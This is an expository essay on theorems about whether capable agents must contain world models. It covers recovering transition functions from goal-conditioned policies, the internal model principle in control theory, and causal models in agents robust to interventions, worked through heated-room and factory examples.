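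## The claim that a wide range of goals forces a model

The metal strip in the heated room can do without a model because it serves one fixed goal. An agent that receives a new goal each time and has to act well for whichever goal arrives is in a different position. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), in *General agents need world models*, proved that if such an agent succeeds often enough at a wide enough range of goals, an observer can work out the transition function of its environment from its choices alone. (*General agents contain world models* is a later version of the same paper, with Bellot as a fourth author.)

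The paper compares this with two more familiar inferences. Planning takes an environment and a goal and produces a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning takes an environment and a policy and infers the goal. The theorem covers the remaining case, inferring the environment from the goals and the policy.

### Environments, goals and failure rates

The theorem applies to environments with finitely many states, at least two actions and transition probabilities that do not change over time. The agent sees the state and can eventually get from any state to any other. Success means achieving a goal, and there are no rewards.

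Goals consist of sub-goals. A sub-goal is a set of acceptable states and actions together with a time for reaching it: now, at the next step, or eventually. A sequential goal is an ordered list of sub-goals, and its depth n is the number of sub-goals. An either-or goal combines several sequential goals, and the agent succeeds if it completes any one of them. For example, a cleaning robot may have to clean the kitchen and the living room, in either order, and then return to its charger. This is an either-or goal with two alternatives, each of depth 3.

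The agent is a deterministic goal-conditioned policy that may use its whole history. Its failure rate δ is the largest fraction, over all goals up to depth n, by which its chance of success falls short of the best achievable chance. If the best possible policy achieves one of these goals with probability 0.6, an agent with δ = 0.2 achieves it with probability at least 0.48.

### How a first action reveals a probability

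With better insulation, the warm room from the heater example turns cold with probability 0.3 if the controller leaves the heater idle for an hour. As before, heating always produces a warm room, and a cold room stays cold without heating. An observer wants to work out this probability from the controller's choices, without measuring anything in the room.

The room starts cold. The observer picks a number r and gives the controller an either-or goal with two options:

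- "At most r": heat in the first hour, then leave a warm room unheated ten times, with the room turning cold at most r times.
- "More than r": idle in the first hour, then leave a warm room unheated ten times, with the room turning cold more than r times.

The controller's first action commits it to one option, since heating rules out "more than r" and idling rules out "at most r". After that, it cannot improve its chance of success. Whenever the room turns cold, the controller can heat it and begin another trial, and because there is no deadline, it always completes all ten. The room turns cold with probability 0.3 in each trial, independently of the others, so the number of cold outcomes follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in ten tosses of a biased coin.

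| r | Chance of at most r | Chance of more than r | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | Idle |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Idle |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Idle |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Heat |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Heat |

An optimal controller switches from idling to heating at r = 3, the median number of cold outcomes. The median of a binomial distribution is always within one of its mean, which is the number of trials times the probability. Dividing the switching point by the number of trials therefore gives an estimate of 3/10 for the probability of a cold outcome.

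The estimate is exact here only by luck. An optimal controller would switch at 3 for any probability between about 0.26 and 0.36, so ten trials cannot distinguish a room with a probability of 0.28 from one with 0.34, though more trials would narrow the range.

The same method works for any state s, action a and next state s′. The agent travels to s, takes action a, may or may not land in s′, and returns to s for the next trial. Because it can reach any state from any other and has unlimited time, it completes every trip with probability 1, so the rest of the environment doesn't affect the odds. An observer who repeats this for every combination of s, a and s′ recovers the whole transition function.

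### How accurate the estimate is

A nearly optimal agent may switch at the wrong point, but only where the two options have similar chances of success. In the room, a controller that chooses "at most 2" succeeds with probability 0.38 instead of 0.62, a failure rate of 0.38 relative to the better option. Choosing "more than 3" is worse, with a failure rate of 0.46. So a controller with δ = 0.2 must switch at 3, one with δ = 0.4 may switch at 2 or 3, and one with δ = 0.5 may switch at 2, 3 or 4.

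For the general bound, let P be the transition probability, m the number of trials, X the number of successful trials and k the smallest r at which the agent goes for "at most r". Its choices at k and at k − 1 imply that

P(X ≤ k) and P(X ≥ k) are both at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ).

For an optimal agent the right-hand side is ½, which makes k a median. For other agents it is smaller, so k can lie further out. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much probability can lie far from the mean, then shows that k/m differs from P by at most √(P(1 − P)/(m(1 − δ))). The first action is one sub-goal and each trial uses two more, so m trials have a depth of n = 2m + 1. Writing P̂ for the estimate k/m, Richens and colleagues obtain

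|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an optimal agent and P = 0.3, the bound on the error is about 0.145 at depth 21 (ten trials) and 0.046 at depth 201. Reducing the bound to a tenth takes a hundred times as many trials. Raising the failure rate δ from 0 to 0.5 increases the bound by about 41%. The paper also gives a better approximation for small failure rates and deep goals, in which the error shrinks like δ/√n plus 1/n.

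The method is weak on rare events. With ten trials, an optimal agent chooses "at most 0" whenever the probability is below about 0.067, so the estimate is zero. Its choices are the same whether the outcome never happens or happens 6% of the time. To detect an outcome with a probability of one in a thousand, an observer would need goals with about 700 trials.

### Goals that end at the next step

A wide range of goals does not force an agent to have a model if all the goals are immediate. Richens and colleagues prove this for agents that are optimal for every goal about the next state but may fail at any longer-term goal. In the room example, such a controller leaves a warm room unheated if the goal is a cold room in an hour, and heats it if the goal is a warm one. These choices are optimal whether the unheated room has a 30% or a 0.1% chance of turning cold, so the controller can make them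 without knowing that chance.

In general, an agent of this kind needs only a list that gives, for each starting state and each set of target states, the action most likely to reach that set. Any such list is consistent with an environment in which all actions have the same effects, because every action is then equally good. In that environment the probability of moving from s to s′ could be anything from 0 to 1, so the policy places no limit on any single transition probability.

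The policy does show how actions compare, but it gives no scale for measuring their probabilities. The controller's choice to idle shows that idling is at least as likely as heating to make the room cold, so someone who already knew the probability for one action would learn a limit on the other. Longer goals provide a scale because the observer can vary r, just as the ticket price is varied in the coin example. Even a single trial, at depth 3, shows whether a probability is above or below one half.

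### An experiment with unreliable agents

No realistic agent has a low failure rate for every goal up to some depth, so Richens and colleagues tested whether their method works when this assumption fails. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, using 10 agents with different runs for each amount of experience. They then queried the agents with simpler goals, which were to either bring about an outcome several times in a row or avoid it several times in a row.

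At every level of experience, the agents failed completely at some goals. Their worst-case δ was therefore 1, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a small average error. Agents with more experience could handle deeper goals at the same average failure rate, and the average error fell roughly as n^(−1/2), where n is the depth they could handle. The theorem's worst-case bound shrinks at the same rate.

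This is good evidence for the recovery method, but weaker evidence that capable agents must acquire models. All of the agents estimated the transition function explicitly and planned with it. The method had access only to their choices, but in each case there was a model to recover. The results also level off in a way that fits this reading:

| Steps of experience | Average error, depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
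|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

For a given amount of experience, deeper goals soon stop helping. They let the observer read the agent's estimates more precisely, but only more experience corrects the errors in those estimates. Richens and colleagues similarly note that if an agent is nearly optimal according to its own model but not in the real environment, the same procedure recovers the agent's model.

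### Agents that randomize

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomize between the two options. At r = 2 in the room, a controller with δ = 0.2 that does not randomize must go for "more than 2". One that randomizes can go for "at most 2" up to 53% of the time and still achieve 80% of the best possible chance. However, it must choose "more than 1" at least 76% of the time at r = 1, and "at most 3" at least 57% of the time at r = 3. An observer who knows how often it picks each option can therefore narrow the switch to 2 or 3, but cannot determine that it is 3.

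The error still shrinks as 1/√n, but the guarantee is weaker. With 100 trials, P = 0.3 and δ = 0.2, Cifuentes's bound on the error is about 0.081, compared with 0.051 for an agent that does not randomize. He sees a parallel in tests for prime numbers, where a simple randomized test relies on less mathematics than the efficient deterministic one.

His proof also requires δ to be below ½. The chances of "at most r" and "more than r" add up to 1, so a controller that picks between them with a fair coin succeeds half the time, whatever the transition probability. No policy's chance of success can exceed 1, so this controller's failure rate on these goals is at most ½, and it meets the requirement for δ = ½ without any information about the room.

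### Agents that cannot see the state

Cifuentes also proves the result for agents that receive only partial or unreliable observations. It holds even when every state looks the same, so the agent can never tell where it is. This seems paradoxical, since such an agent could hardly navigate.

This is because these goals do not require navigation. Suppose the controller has no thermometer and, after its first action, tosses a coin every hour to decide whether to heat. It will eventually leave a warm room unheated ten times, and the number of those times that the room turns cold will have the same distribution as before. Random behaviour after the first action is therefore optimal. The controller's only real decision is that first action, which requires knowing only the odds.

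Cifuentes points out that the result depends on goals referring to the true states, which means an agent can achieve a goal without ever knowing that it has. If the goals referred to observations instead, and all states looked the same, every policy would do equally well, so an optimal agent would need no information about the transition function. He leaves open which transitions one could recover in less extreme cases.

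The theorem also sets no penalty for time, so a slow success counts as much as a fast one. Wandering at random is optimal only for this reason, and Cifuentes suggests that adding a penalty might make the theorem false. The value of each option would then depend on how quickly the agent could get back to the starting state between trials, so one could no longer calculate it from a single transition probability.

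### Goals with only two alternatives

The formal goal for "at most 3 times in ten" is long because it has to include a separate sequential goal for every permitted order of outcomes. There are 176 such sequences for "at most 3" and 848 for "more than 3". With 100 trials, the total is about 10³⁰. Cifuentes shows that either-or goals with just two sequences are enough.

In the room example, one sequence could be to heat first and then have the room turn cold on the first trial, and the other could be to idle first and then have the room stay warm on m trials in a row. The first has a probability of 0.3, and the second has a probability of 0.7 for one trial, 0.49 for two, 0.343 for three and 0.240 for four. An optimal controller therefore switches to the first sequence when m reaches 4, which shows that the probability of turning cold is between about 0.276 and 0.318. In this example, goals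 with at most four trials give a narrower range than the earlier goals did with ten.

The full method varies the length of both sequences. For deterministic agents with δ below ½, the error shrinks like (log n)/n, which is faster than 1/√n. Richens and colleagues had used goals of this type in their experiment, but with a weaker guarantee. Cifuentes's version also assumes much less about the agent, because limiting each goal to two alternatives makes the number of possible goals grow far more slowly with depth.

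### Recovering the dynamics from values

Some years earlier, Alex Turner had mentioned a related result in an online exchange with Wentworth, who was then working on a theorem about regulators. Turner's result was that one can compute all the optimal value functions of a Markov decision process if and only if one knows its dynamics up to isomorphism, that is, up to a relabelling of the states and actions.

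Value iteration computes values from the dynamics. The earlier count of equations and unknowns applies to the reverse problem, computing the dynamics from values. In the environment with 20 states, tables of action values for 19 suitably different reward functions would give enough equations to determine every transition probability.

Action values are numbers that combine rewards with probabilities, so it is not very surprising that enough of them determine the environment's dynamics. The theorem of Richens and colleagues uses less information, because the observer sees only which action the agent chooses.

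### What it takes to pass

Giving the controller one of the proof's goals is very close to asking it whether an unheated room will turn cold more than 30% of the time. The controller answers with its first action, and Cifuentes's argument shows that its later actions take no skill. On this reading, the theorem establishes that an agent that correctly answers enough questions about transition probabilities has information about those probabilities. That is true but much less striking than the claim that flexible behaviour requires a world model.

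Richens and colleagues can reply that these are still goals, so an agent that succeeds at every goal up to a given depth must also succeed at these. They also think many other sets of goals would likely support the same conclusion. But an agent could be excellent at fetching, cleaning and finding its way and still be poor at judging whether something will happen more than three times in ten. The theorem does not apply to such an agent, and most agents that people would call general may be like this.

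The theorem does avoid the main weakness of Conant and Ashby's theorem, whose "model" could be a constant, because here the observer obtains an approximate transition function. It is also consistent with the earlier argument that a policy for a single task has too little room to encode the transition function, since a goal-conditioned policy contains a separate policy for every goal.

A lookup table could pass the test too. For the ten-trial goals in the room, it needs 11 entries, with "idle" for r = 0, 1 and 2 and "heat" for the rest. The environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, so a table for all of them needs 22,000 entries. Another 400 entries could list the action to take in each state to reach each other state. The whole table would fit in less than three kilobytes. An agent that used it would perform optimally on every goal in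 the proof without computing a prediction, although whoever filled in the table would have needed to know the probabilities.

One possible reply is that no table could cover *all* goals up to a given depth. Even the room has 48 sub-goals, since there are 16 sets of states and actions and three options for when to reach each. These sub-goals form 2,304 ordered pairs, which can be combined into either-or goals in 2²³⁰⁴ ways, although many of these are equivalent or impossible. The online essay *what environment properties select agents for world modeling* adds that limited training data, as well as limited memory, rules out such tables in practice.

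This reply is reasonable, but it differs from the theorem's argument. The proof uses only a small set of goals, which a small table can handle. If an agent succeeded across a range of goals too wide for any table to cover, that would be good evidence that it computes its answers, as in the earlier argument about program length, but the theorem does not establish how it computes them.

### Determining a model and using one

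Richens and colleagues write that their theorem proves that the agent's policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses this model, for instance to plan. They also decline to draw conclusions about what the agent knows.

They go further when they conclude that there is "no model-free path to general agents", which is true only if a model means information about the environment. Q-learning, a model-free method, could treat the goal as part of the state and learn a value for each action under each goal. If it succeeded at all the goals in the proof, an observer could work out the transition function from its choices, but the agent would still choose its actions without predicting the next state.

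To become general in this sense, an agent must acquire, in some form, enough information to determine the transition function to the accuracy given by the theorem's bound. Richens and colleagues therefore infer that training such an agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its environment. If the environment is too complex or offers too little data for anyone to learn such a model, no training method can guarantee success at long sequences of sub-goals.

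### Agents with uneven abilities

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) criticize the assumption of a single failure rate for all goals. They prove that if an agent's policy is not optimal and depends only on the present state and the goal, the agent exceeds any failure rate δ below 1 at some depth. Intuitively, small shortfalls compound. If an agent's probability of achieving each sub-goal is 99% of the best possible, its probability of achieving 500 in a row is less than 1% of the best possible.

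This is consistent with the original theorem, which fixes the depth in advance and allows the agent to use its history. The criticism is that the theorem's premise will rarely hold for deep goals, which are the ones that give accurate estimates. Richens and colleagues partly anticipate this, since their proof needs only a few goals for each transition, so the transition's probability can be estimated even from an agent that does very badly at unrelated goals.

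Lu and colleagues build their alternative on the same idea. They ask for a low failure rate only on goals about one particular transition, and then bound the error for that transition by

1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ),

for δ below ½. They present this as a tighter guarantee, and for moderate depths it is. With P = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and n = 100, it gives 0.032, while the original bound gives 0.069. But the second term does not shrink as the goals get deeper. At n = 1,000 their bound is 0.027 and the original is 0.022.

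Their procedure for certifying a transition must also check the agent's choices against the true transition probability, or a good independent estimate of it. Lu and colleagues argue that some outside check is unavoidable. If an agent performs badly at a set of goals, one can construct a different environment in which the same behaviour would count as good. An observer who sees only the agent's choices therefore cannot tell whether they reflect the real environment or a mistaken picture of it.

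They tested the procedure in a maze with 625 cells. When they placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed certification, the agent found nearly optimal routes to both. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed, it often got stuck in loops. As in the earlier experiment, the agent planned with an explicit model learned from experience, so the test shows where a model is reliable but doesn't show whether an agent needs one.

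### From choices to memory

In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) point out that the observer in these theorems finds the model by giving the agent one known goal after another and comparing its responses. The model is therefore a property of the whole mapping from goals to behaviour, and need not be present in the agent's memory at any one time. They ask what the memory must contain if the agent could be in any of several environments and isn't told which.

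Suppose two environments share a state that any nearly optimal agent must pass through, and no action there is good in both. Yamin and colleagues prove that a nearly optimal agent must reach that state with different memories in the two environments. For example, if some rooms have the heater's switch wired backwards, a controller in a cold room must remember which kind of room it is in. The reasoning resembles Wentworth's.

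That takes one bit, which carries no information about how fast an unheated room cools. Yamin and colleagues therefore say that a difference in memory does not imply that anyone could decode the full transition function from it. To show that decoding is possible, they also assume that the memory is sufficient to estimate action values for a further set of goals, each of which tests a prediction about the next state. If these goals are varied enough, an observer can decode an approximate transition function from the memory. The result depends mostly on this added assumption, because the value of each action under such a goal is already the average of some quantity over the possible next states.

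## The claim that robustness to change forces a model

A controller can be perfect for one system and fail as soon as a part wears out. Control theorists have therefore asked what a controller must contain if its success is to survive changes in the system. Their best-known answer is the internal model principle. Wonham and Francis (1976), in *The internal model principle of control theory*, proved it under four conditions:

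- The system is linear, which means that its responses to separate inputs simply add up, and its equations stay the same over time.
- The disturbance obeys a known linear equation, but its starting value is unknown.
- The regulated quantity must settle exactly on its target, whatever that starting value.
- It must still do so after small changes in the system's parameters, with no change to the controller.

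Under these conditions, the controller must use feedback from the regulated quantity, and the feedback path must contain a copy of the disturbance's dynamics. If the controller regulates several quantities, it needs several copies.

### Three controllers for one room

Let x be the number of degrees by which a room is above its target temperature, and x′ the rate at which x changes:

x′ = −x + bu + d.

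The term −x means the room drifts back towards the target by itself. The controller sets u, the output of a machine that heats the room when u is positive and cools it when u is negative. The machine's strength is b, and d = 2 is the warming effect of steady sunshine.

One controller measures the sunshine and sets u = −d. The temperature stops changing at x = 2 − 2b. At b = 1 the error is zero, but if wear reduces the machine's strength b to 0.8, the room ends up 0.4 degrees too warm.

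A proportional controller with u = −9x responds only to the error, not to the sunshine. The error settles at 2/(1 + 9b), which is 0.2 at b = 1 and 0.24 at b = 0.8. Raising the gain from 9 to 99 cuts the error at b = 1 to 0.02, but no finite gain removes it, because the machine would switch off at zero error. Feedback alone can reduce the final error only if the designer accepts high gain, a lesson that Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, traces to the 1930s.

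The third controller adds an integrator, a variable z that accumulates the error over time, so that z′ = x. With u = −9x − z, the system can settle only when z stops changing, which requires x = 0. At that point bz = 2, so z has reached 2 if b = 1 and 2.5 if b = 0.8. Any departure from this state dies out as long as b is positive. The error therefore vanishes for every positive b, although the controller has no information about b in advance. (If b were negative, the machine would heat the room when it should cool it, and the error would grow.)

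### What the integrator copies

Steady sunshine satisfies d′ = 0, whatever its strength. Once the error is zero, the integrator satisfies the same equation, z′ = 0. In this sense it copies the disturbance's dynamics, though that may be too little to call a "model". The copy doesn't include the strength of the sunshine, and the integrator reaches the right value by accumulating errors.

Other disturbances need other copies:

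| Disturbance | Its equation | Error left by one integrator at b = 1 | What removes the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, d = 2 | d′ = 0 | 0 | One integrator |
| Steadily rising, d = 2t | d″ = 0 | 2 | Two integrators in series |
| Wave, d = 2 sin t | d″ = −d | Swings between −0.2 and 0.2 | An oscillator with the same frequency |

The oscillator has two variables, z and w, with z′ = w + x and w′ = −z. When the error x is zero, these give z″ = −z, the wave's equation. If the wave speeds up by 10%, an error of about 0.18 degrees returns. The principle therefore ensures robustness to changes in the room and the machine, but not in the disturbance's equation.

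Wonham illustrates the copy with Mark Twain's memoir of training as a river pilot, in which Twain's teacher told him to learn the river's shape so well that he could steer by the shape in his head. In Wonham's mathematics, a small change may move the disturbance to a neighbouring path, but that path still follows the same dynamics.

### Why robustness requires the copy

To hold x at zero, the controller must supply u = −d/b indefinitely. Suppose it measures both d and x but has no part that can hold a constant value without input. Because it is linear, its final output at zero error must be cd for some fixed c. Holding x at zero requires c = −1/b, so any given c works for only one value of b. The controller that sets u = −d has c = −1, so it works at b = 1 and fails at b = 0.8.

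A controller that works for a range of b must be able to hold different outputs for the same sunshine and the same zero error. It therefore needs a part that keeps whatever constant value z it has reached, so z′ = 0 while the error is zero. The error has to drive this part, because nothing else the controller measures, including d, shows that the output is wrong.

Without the robustness requirement, the integrator is unnecessary. If b is exactly 1, the controller can measure the sunshine d and set u = −d. If the sunshine is also always 2, the controller can output −2 forever and needs no sensor.

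Wonham divides the principle into two assertions. The first is that a controller that regulates perfectly using only error feedback has an internal model. The second is that a controller whose perfect regulation is also robust must have both error feedback and an internal model. In the room example, a controller that measures only x needs the integrator even when b is known to be 1, because nothing else can produce an output that matches sunshine of unknown strength when the error is zero. A controller that can also measure the sunshine needs the integrator only when b may vary.

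The integrator contains a copy of the disturbance, whereas Conant and Ashby claimed that a regulator must model the system it regulates. The integrator's equation doesn't describe how quickly the room cools or how strong the machine is. Even the copy of the disturbance is unnecessary if an error of 0.02 degrees is acceptable, because the proportional controller with a gain of 99 achieves that and copies nothing.

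### The principle without linear equations

Wonham also proves a version that uses only sets and functions, so it can apply to systems that are not linear. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, restate this version with four assumptions:

- An environment, which evolves by itself, acts on a plant (the thing to be regulated), while the plant and a controller act on each other.
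- From any starting point, the whole system eventually enters a set of target states and stays there.
- Once the system has settled there, the controller's next state depends only on its present state.
- Each state of the settled environment then goes with exactly one state of the whole system.

They define a model as a simpler system whose states correspond to groups of states in the original. Updating the original and then finding the matching group must give the same result as updating the model. By this definition, the first three assumptions imply that the settled controller models the whole settled system, including the plant and the controller itself. The fourth assumption is needed to conclude that the controller models the environment.

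Baltieri and colleagues find the fourth assumption hard to motivate. It can fail even in the heated room. If two integrators both accumulate the error and the controller subtracts their sum, the error still goes to zero, but the sunshine determines only the sum. How the sum divides between the integrators depends on their starting values, so one state of the environment can occur with many states of the whole system.

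The third assumption, that the settled controller needs no input, follows naturally from the idea of responding only to errors, but it is a strong assumption. A controller that has to keep the temperature within a margin despite random gusts must go on reacting to them, so it never runs without input. *Seven ways to improve the Internal Model Principle*, a May 2025 LessWrong essay, adds that in many real control systems the error shrinks without ever reaching zero.

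A reader of the same author's earlier explainer, *The Internal Model Principle*, asked whether the theorem simply assumes its conclusion. The author replied that this "sounds about right", and that the theorem is interesting because of Wonham's claim that the assumptions hold naturally for working controllers. This is a fair description of the general version, but the principle has more content for linear systems. There, the need for an integrator follows from what the controller must achieve, without assuming that the controller runs by itself.

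*Seven ways to improve the Internal Model Principle* also objects that the general version does not require the controller to do anything. Two accurate clocks, one in Aberystwyth and one in Brighton, always have corresponding states, so by the principle's standard each models the other. But if somebody smashes the Brighton clock, the Aberystwyth clock keeps running as before. The integrator does respond to its surroundings. If the sunshine rises from 2 to 3, the room warms and z increases until it reaches 3/b.

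Other objections in the essay apply to the integrator too. The principle describes the controller only while the system is in good states, so it doesn't show that the controller models the bad states it must escape. The principle also leaves out chance, and a controller that runs by itself cannot stay synchronized with an environment that changes at random. Wonham himself says the principle represents "only a primitive 'intelligence'", and he leaves learning and adaptation open.

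### Acting well after an announced change

The integrator compensates for a weaker machine by correcting errors after they occur. An agent that must choose well immediately after a change has no errors to learn from yet. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that if such an agent can adapt to a large enough set of changes, one can recover a causal model of its environment from its policies.

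A causal model here is a causal Bayesian network. It has a graph with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, and it gives the probability of each variable's values for every combination of values of its direct causes. Unlike a list of correlations, it predicts what will happen if somebody intervenes to change a variable.

The agent sees some or none of the variables and makes one decision. Its utility depends on the decision and the environment. Richens and Everitt make two main assumptions. The first is that the decision doesn't affect the environmental variables that the utility depends on, which is usually true of predictions. The second is that no single policy is optimal for every possible distribution of those variables. If one were, the agent could ignore the environment.

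The changes are called local interventions. Each changes a variable by a rule that depends on no other variable, for example by fixing its value, adding a constant to it or swapping true and false. An intervention may also be a mixture, in which one of several changes is chosen at random. The agent is told which intervention has occurred but cannot retrain. Its regret δ, the amount by which its expected utility falls short of the best possible, must stay below a fixed limit for every intervention.

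### Finding a cause in an agent's predictions

Suppose an agent predicts whether the motor of a factory machine is hot and earns 1 point if it is right. It cannot see the machine, but it has records of many others:

| | Hot motor | Cool motor |
|---|---|---|
| Slipping belt | 45% | 5% |
| Sound belt | 15% | 35% |

Overall, 60% of motors are hot, so the best prediction is "hot". The records do not show whether slipping belts heat the motors or hot motors make the belts slip. The two possibilities matter as soon as somebody intervenes:

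| Intervention | Hot motors if slipping causes heat | Hot motors if heat causes slipping |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% |
| Replace every belt so that none slips | 30% | 60% |
| Loosen every belt so that all slip | 90% | 60% |

After someone replaces the belts, the agent should switch its prediction from "hot" to "cool" if slipping causes heat, but should still predict "hot" if heat causes slipping.

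An observer can also recover the exact percentages with mixtures. The observer tells the agent that a random share q of the machines have had their belts replaced and the rest have had their motors heated. If slipping causes heat, the chance that a machine is hot is 0.3q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.7q. An optimal agent predicts "hot" until q reaches about 0.714, where this chance falls to one half. From that value of q, the observer calculates the share of hot motors after the belts are replaced as 1 − 1/(2 × 0.714) = 0.3. A similar test, mixing loosened belts with cooled motors, gives 0.9 for loosened belts. Since the two shares differ, slipping must cause heat.

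In larger networks, Richens and Everitt start with the variables that directly affect the utility and work back through their causes. At each step they fix all variables but one by intervention. That variable then responds only to its direct causes, which reveals what they are.

If δ is 0.05, the agent in the factory may switch anywhere between q = 0.679 and q = 0.75, so the observer's estimate of the 30% could range from 26% to 33%. With δ = 0.1, the range is 22% to 36%. Doubling the regret roughly doubles the error, which is consistent with the general theorem that the error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. Because of this error, weak causal links may go undetected. Richens and Everitt also recovered causal models in this way in simulations with 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables.

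The theorem holds for "almost all" environments, meaning that the exceptions require exact coincidences among the probabilities and utilities. For example, a variable might affect the spread of the agent's payoff but never its average, so none of the agent's choices would depend on it. The theorem also covers only variables that affect the utility, directly or through what the agent sees. In the factory, if heat causes slipping, we could learn from the agent's predictions that slipping does not cause heat, but not how often heat makes a belt slip.

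Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find a good policy after any of these interventions. They call their result "a more precise, causal good regulator theorem".

### Changed environments and changed goals

The theorem in *General agents contain world models* varies the agent's goal but keeps the environment fixed. It recovers the transition function, which can omit causal relations that an agent would need if the environment changed.

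Suppose an agent starts the machines every morning and inspects the belts and motors every evening. The percentages in the first factory table are then the transition function for the action "run the machine". Any slipping or heating happens during the day, within one time step, so the table is the same whichever causes the other. Even without knowing whether slipping belts heat motors, an agent that knows this table can plan optimally for any goal about what it will find in the evenings, such as three hot motors in a row or a sound belt by Friday.

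If somebody fits belts that cannot slip, the table no longer applies. To predict how many motors will be hot that evening, the agent needs to know what happened *within* the day, because the old transition function is consistent with both 30% and 60% of the motors being hot.

This gap exists only for changes outside the agent's control. If the agent could replace the belts itself, the transition function would include the results of doing so, and suitable goals would test whether the agent knew them.

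Richens and Everitt argue that, in their setting, someone who knew how an agent would respond to every change in the environment could work out how to respond to changed goals, but that the converse does not hold. Optimal policies for one utility function under all the interventions determine the causal model, and that model is enough to find optimal policies for other utility functions over the same variables. In the factory, however, an agent could make the best prediction under any scoring rule without knowing the direction of causation.

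### How much the causal theorem establishes

The argument is strongest on where the agent's information comes from. Nobody can tell from the original factory records whether replacing the belts will leave 30% or 60% of the motors hot. An agent that reliably gets this right must have other information, perhaps from experiments or from its designer's assumptions. Richens and Everitt conclude that learning to adapt can involve a hidden causal discovery problem, which may be impossible to solve from the available data.

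Richens and Everitt's phrase "must have learned" is a little too strong, because a designer could have supplied the information. As with the theorem about goals, the agent need not use the model that an observer can recover. They describe its policy only as "informationally equivalent" to a causal model. In the factory, an agent could pass both tests by storing the switching points 0.714 and 0.556 and comparing q with them.

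The required range of changes is also very large and includes interventions on every variable, even those the agent never sees. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had some treatment. To choose well there without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. A doctor who only moves between two wards needs to know much less. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer changes would reveal only part of the causal model.

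The theorem also requires that the decision not affect the environment, which is a more serious restriction for a theorem about regulators. It excludes the heated room and most other control problems. Richens and Everitt expected that the theorem could be extended to such cases. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* later took up this extension, and is cited by both *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) and *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026).

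The theorem assumes that the agent is told about each change, but it also applies to an agent that could do equally well without being told, because that agent could ignore the announcement. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* shows how a causal model can help when the change is unannounced. The planner keeps a joint posterior over the state of the environment and the intervention that may have altered it, and it can still use standard planning methods for partially observed problems. This is an existence result, like the belief-state theorem.

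But if the agent can learn after the change, it may need no causal knowledge. An agent that checks a few dozen motors after the belts have been replaced can count the hot ones and adjust its prediction. An observer could still reconstruct the causal model from the agent's eventual policies for all the different interventions, but the agent would have learned the necessary facts from each new environment in turn. The integrator, which starts with no information about b, handles a weakened machine in a similar way.

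## What counts as having a model

The integrator counts as a model in control theory, and a regulator that always does the same thing counts as one under Conant and Ashby's theorem. An engineer who asked for a model of the room would accept neither. Zhu calls the meaning of "world model" "surprisingly ambiguous" and observes that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing one. According to *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey of the field, vision researchers may judge a world model by how realistic its images are, while reinforcement learning researchers ask whether it improves performance. Results that rely on different meanings may therefore not be comparable.

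The arguments for and against models use at least five standards:

- Dependence: the agent's output is a function of the system's state, as Conant and Ashby require.
- Recovery: an observer can work out the environment's transition function from the policy, as in the theorem about varied goals.
- Memory: what the agent remembers determines the posterior, as in Wentworth's theorem.
- Prediction: an internal part makes predictions about the environment, and the agent's use of them helps to explain its success.
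- Interpretation: an observer can consistently describe the agent as having beliefs about its environment.

Dependence and recovery concern only the policy, so two mechanisms with the same policy always get the same verdict. Memory and prediction concern the mechanism. Interpretation concerns both the mechanism and some of the observer's choices.

### Four mechanisms compared

The table applies the standards to a switch stuck on "heat" (which is optimal when heating is free), a lookup table, the integral controller from the sunny room, and a planner that stores a transition function.

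| Standard | Constant policy | Lookup table | Integral controller | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Yes | Yes | Once settled | Yes |
| Recovery | No | If it covers enough goals | No | If it handles enough goals |
| Memory | No | If it stores the history | Not in general | If it tracks what it cannot see |
| Prediction | No | No | Disputed | Yes |
| Interpretation | Yes, trivially | Yes | Yes | Yes |

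A planner can store the transition function and still fail the recovery standard, as the planner for the heated room does. A planner and a lookup table both pass if they both serve enough goals.

If the agent can no longer observe the evidence when it acts, a lookup table can still work if it takes the whole history as input, but something has to store that history. A planner also needs a record of the past, either a belief state or an equivalent.

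The integral controller is the hardest case. While the room is still settling, the same temperature can produce different outputs, because the output also depends on the accumulated error z. Once the error is gone, z is d/b and the output is −d/b, where d is the sunshine and b is the machine's strength. Anyone who knows b can then calculate the sunshine from z. But if b is unknown, z = 2 could mean strong sunshine and a strong machine or weaker sunshine and a weaker machine. A full record of the temperatures and outputs during settling would distinguish these cases, but the integrator keeps only the ratio.

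People disagree about whether the integrator predicts anything. If the thermometer jams at zero error after the room has settled, the controller will keep cancelling the sunshine for as long as the sunshine stays steady, as if it had forecast that the sunshine would continue. The case for prediction is stronger for the oscillator that cancels a wave, since it would keep producing the wave's future values without any input. But neither device contains information about what would happen if the controller acted differently, so neither could use its "forecast" to compare actions.

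### Thobani's triviality objection

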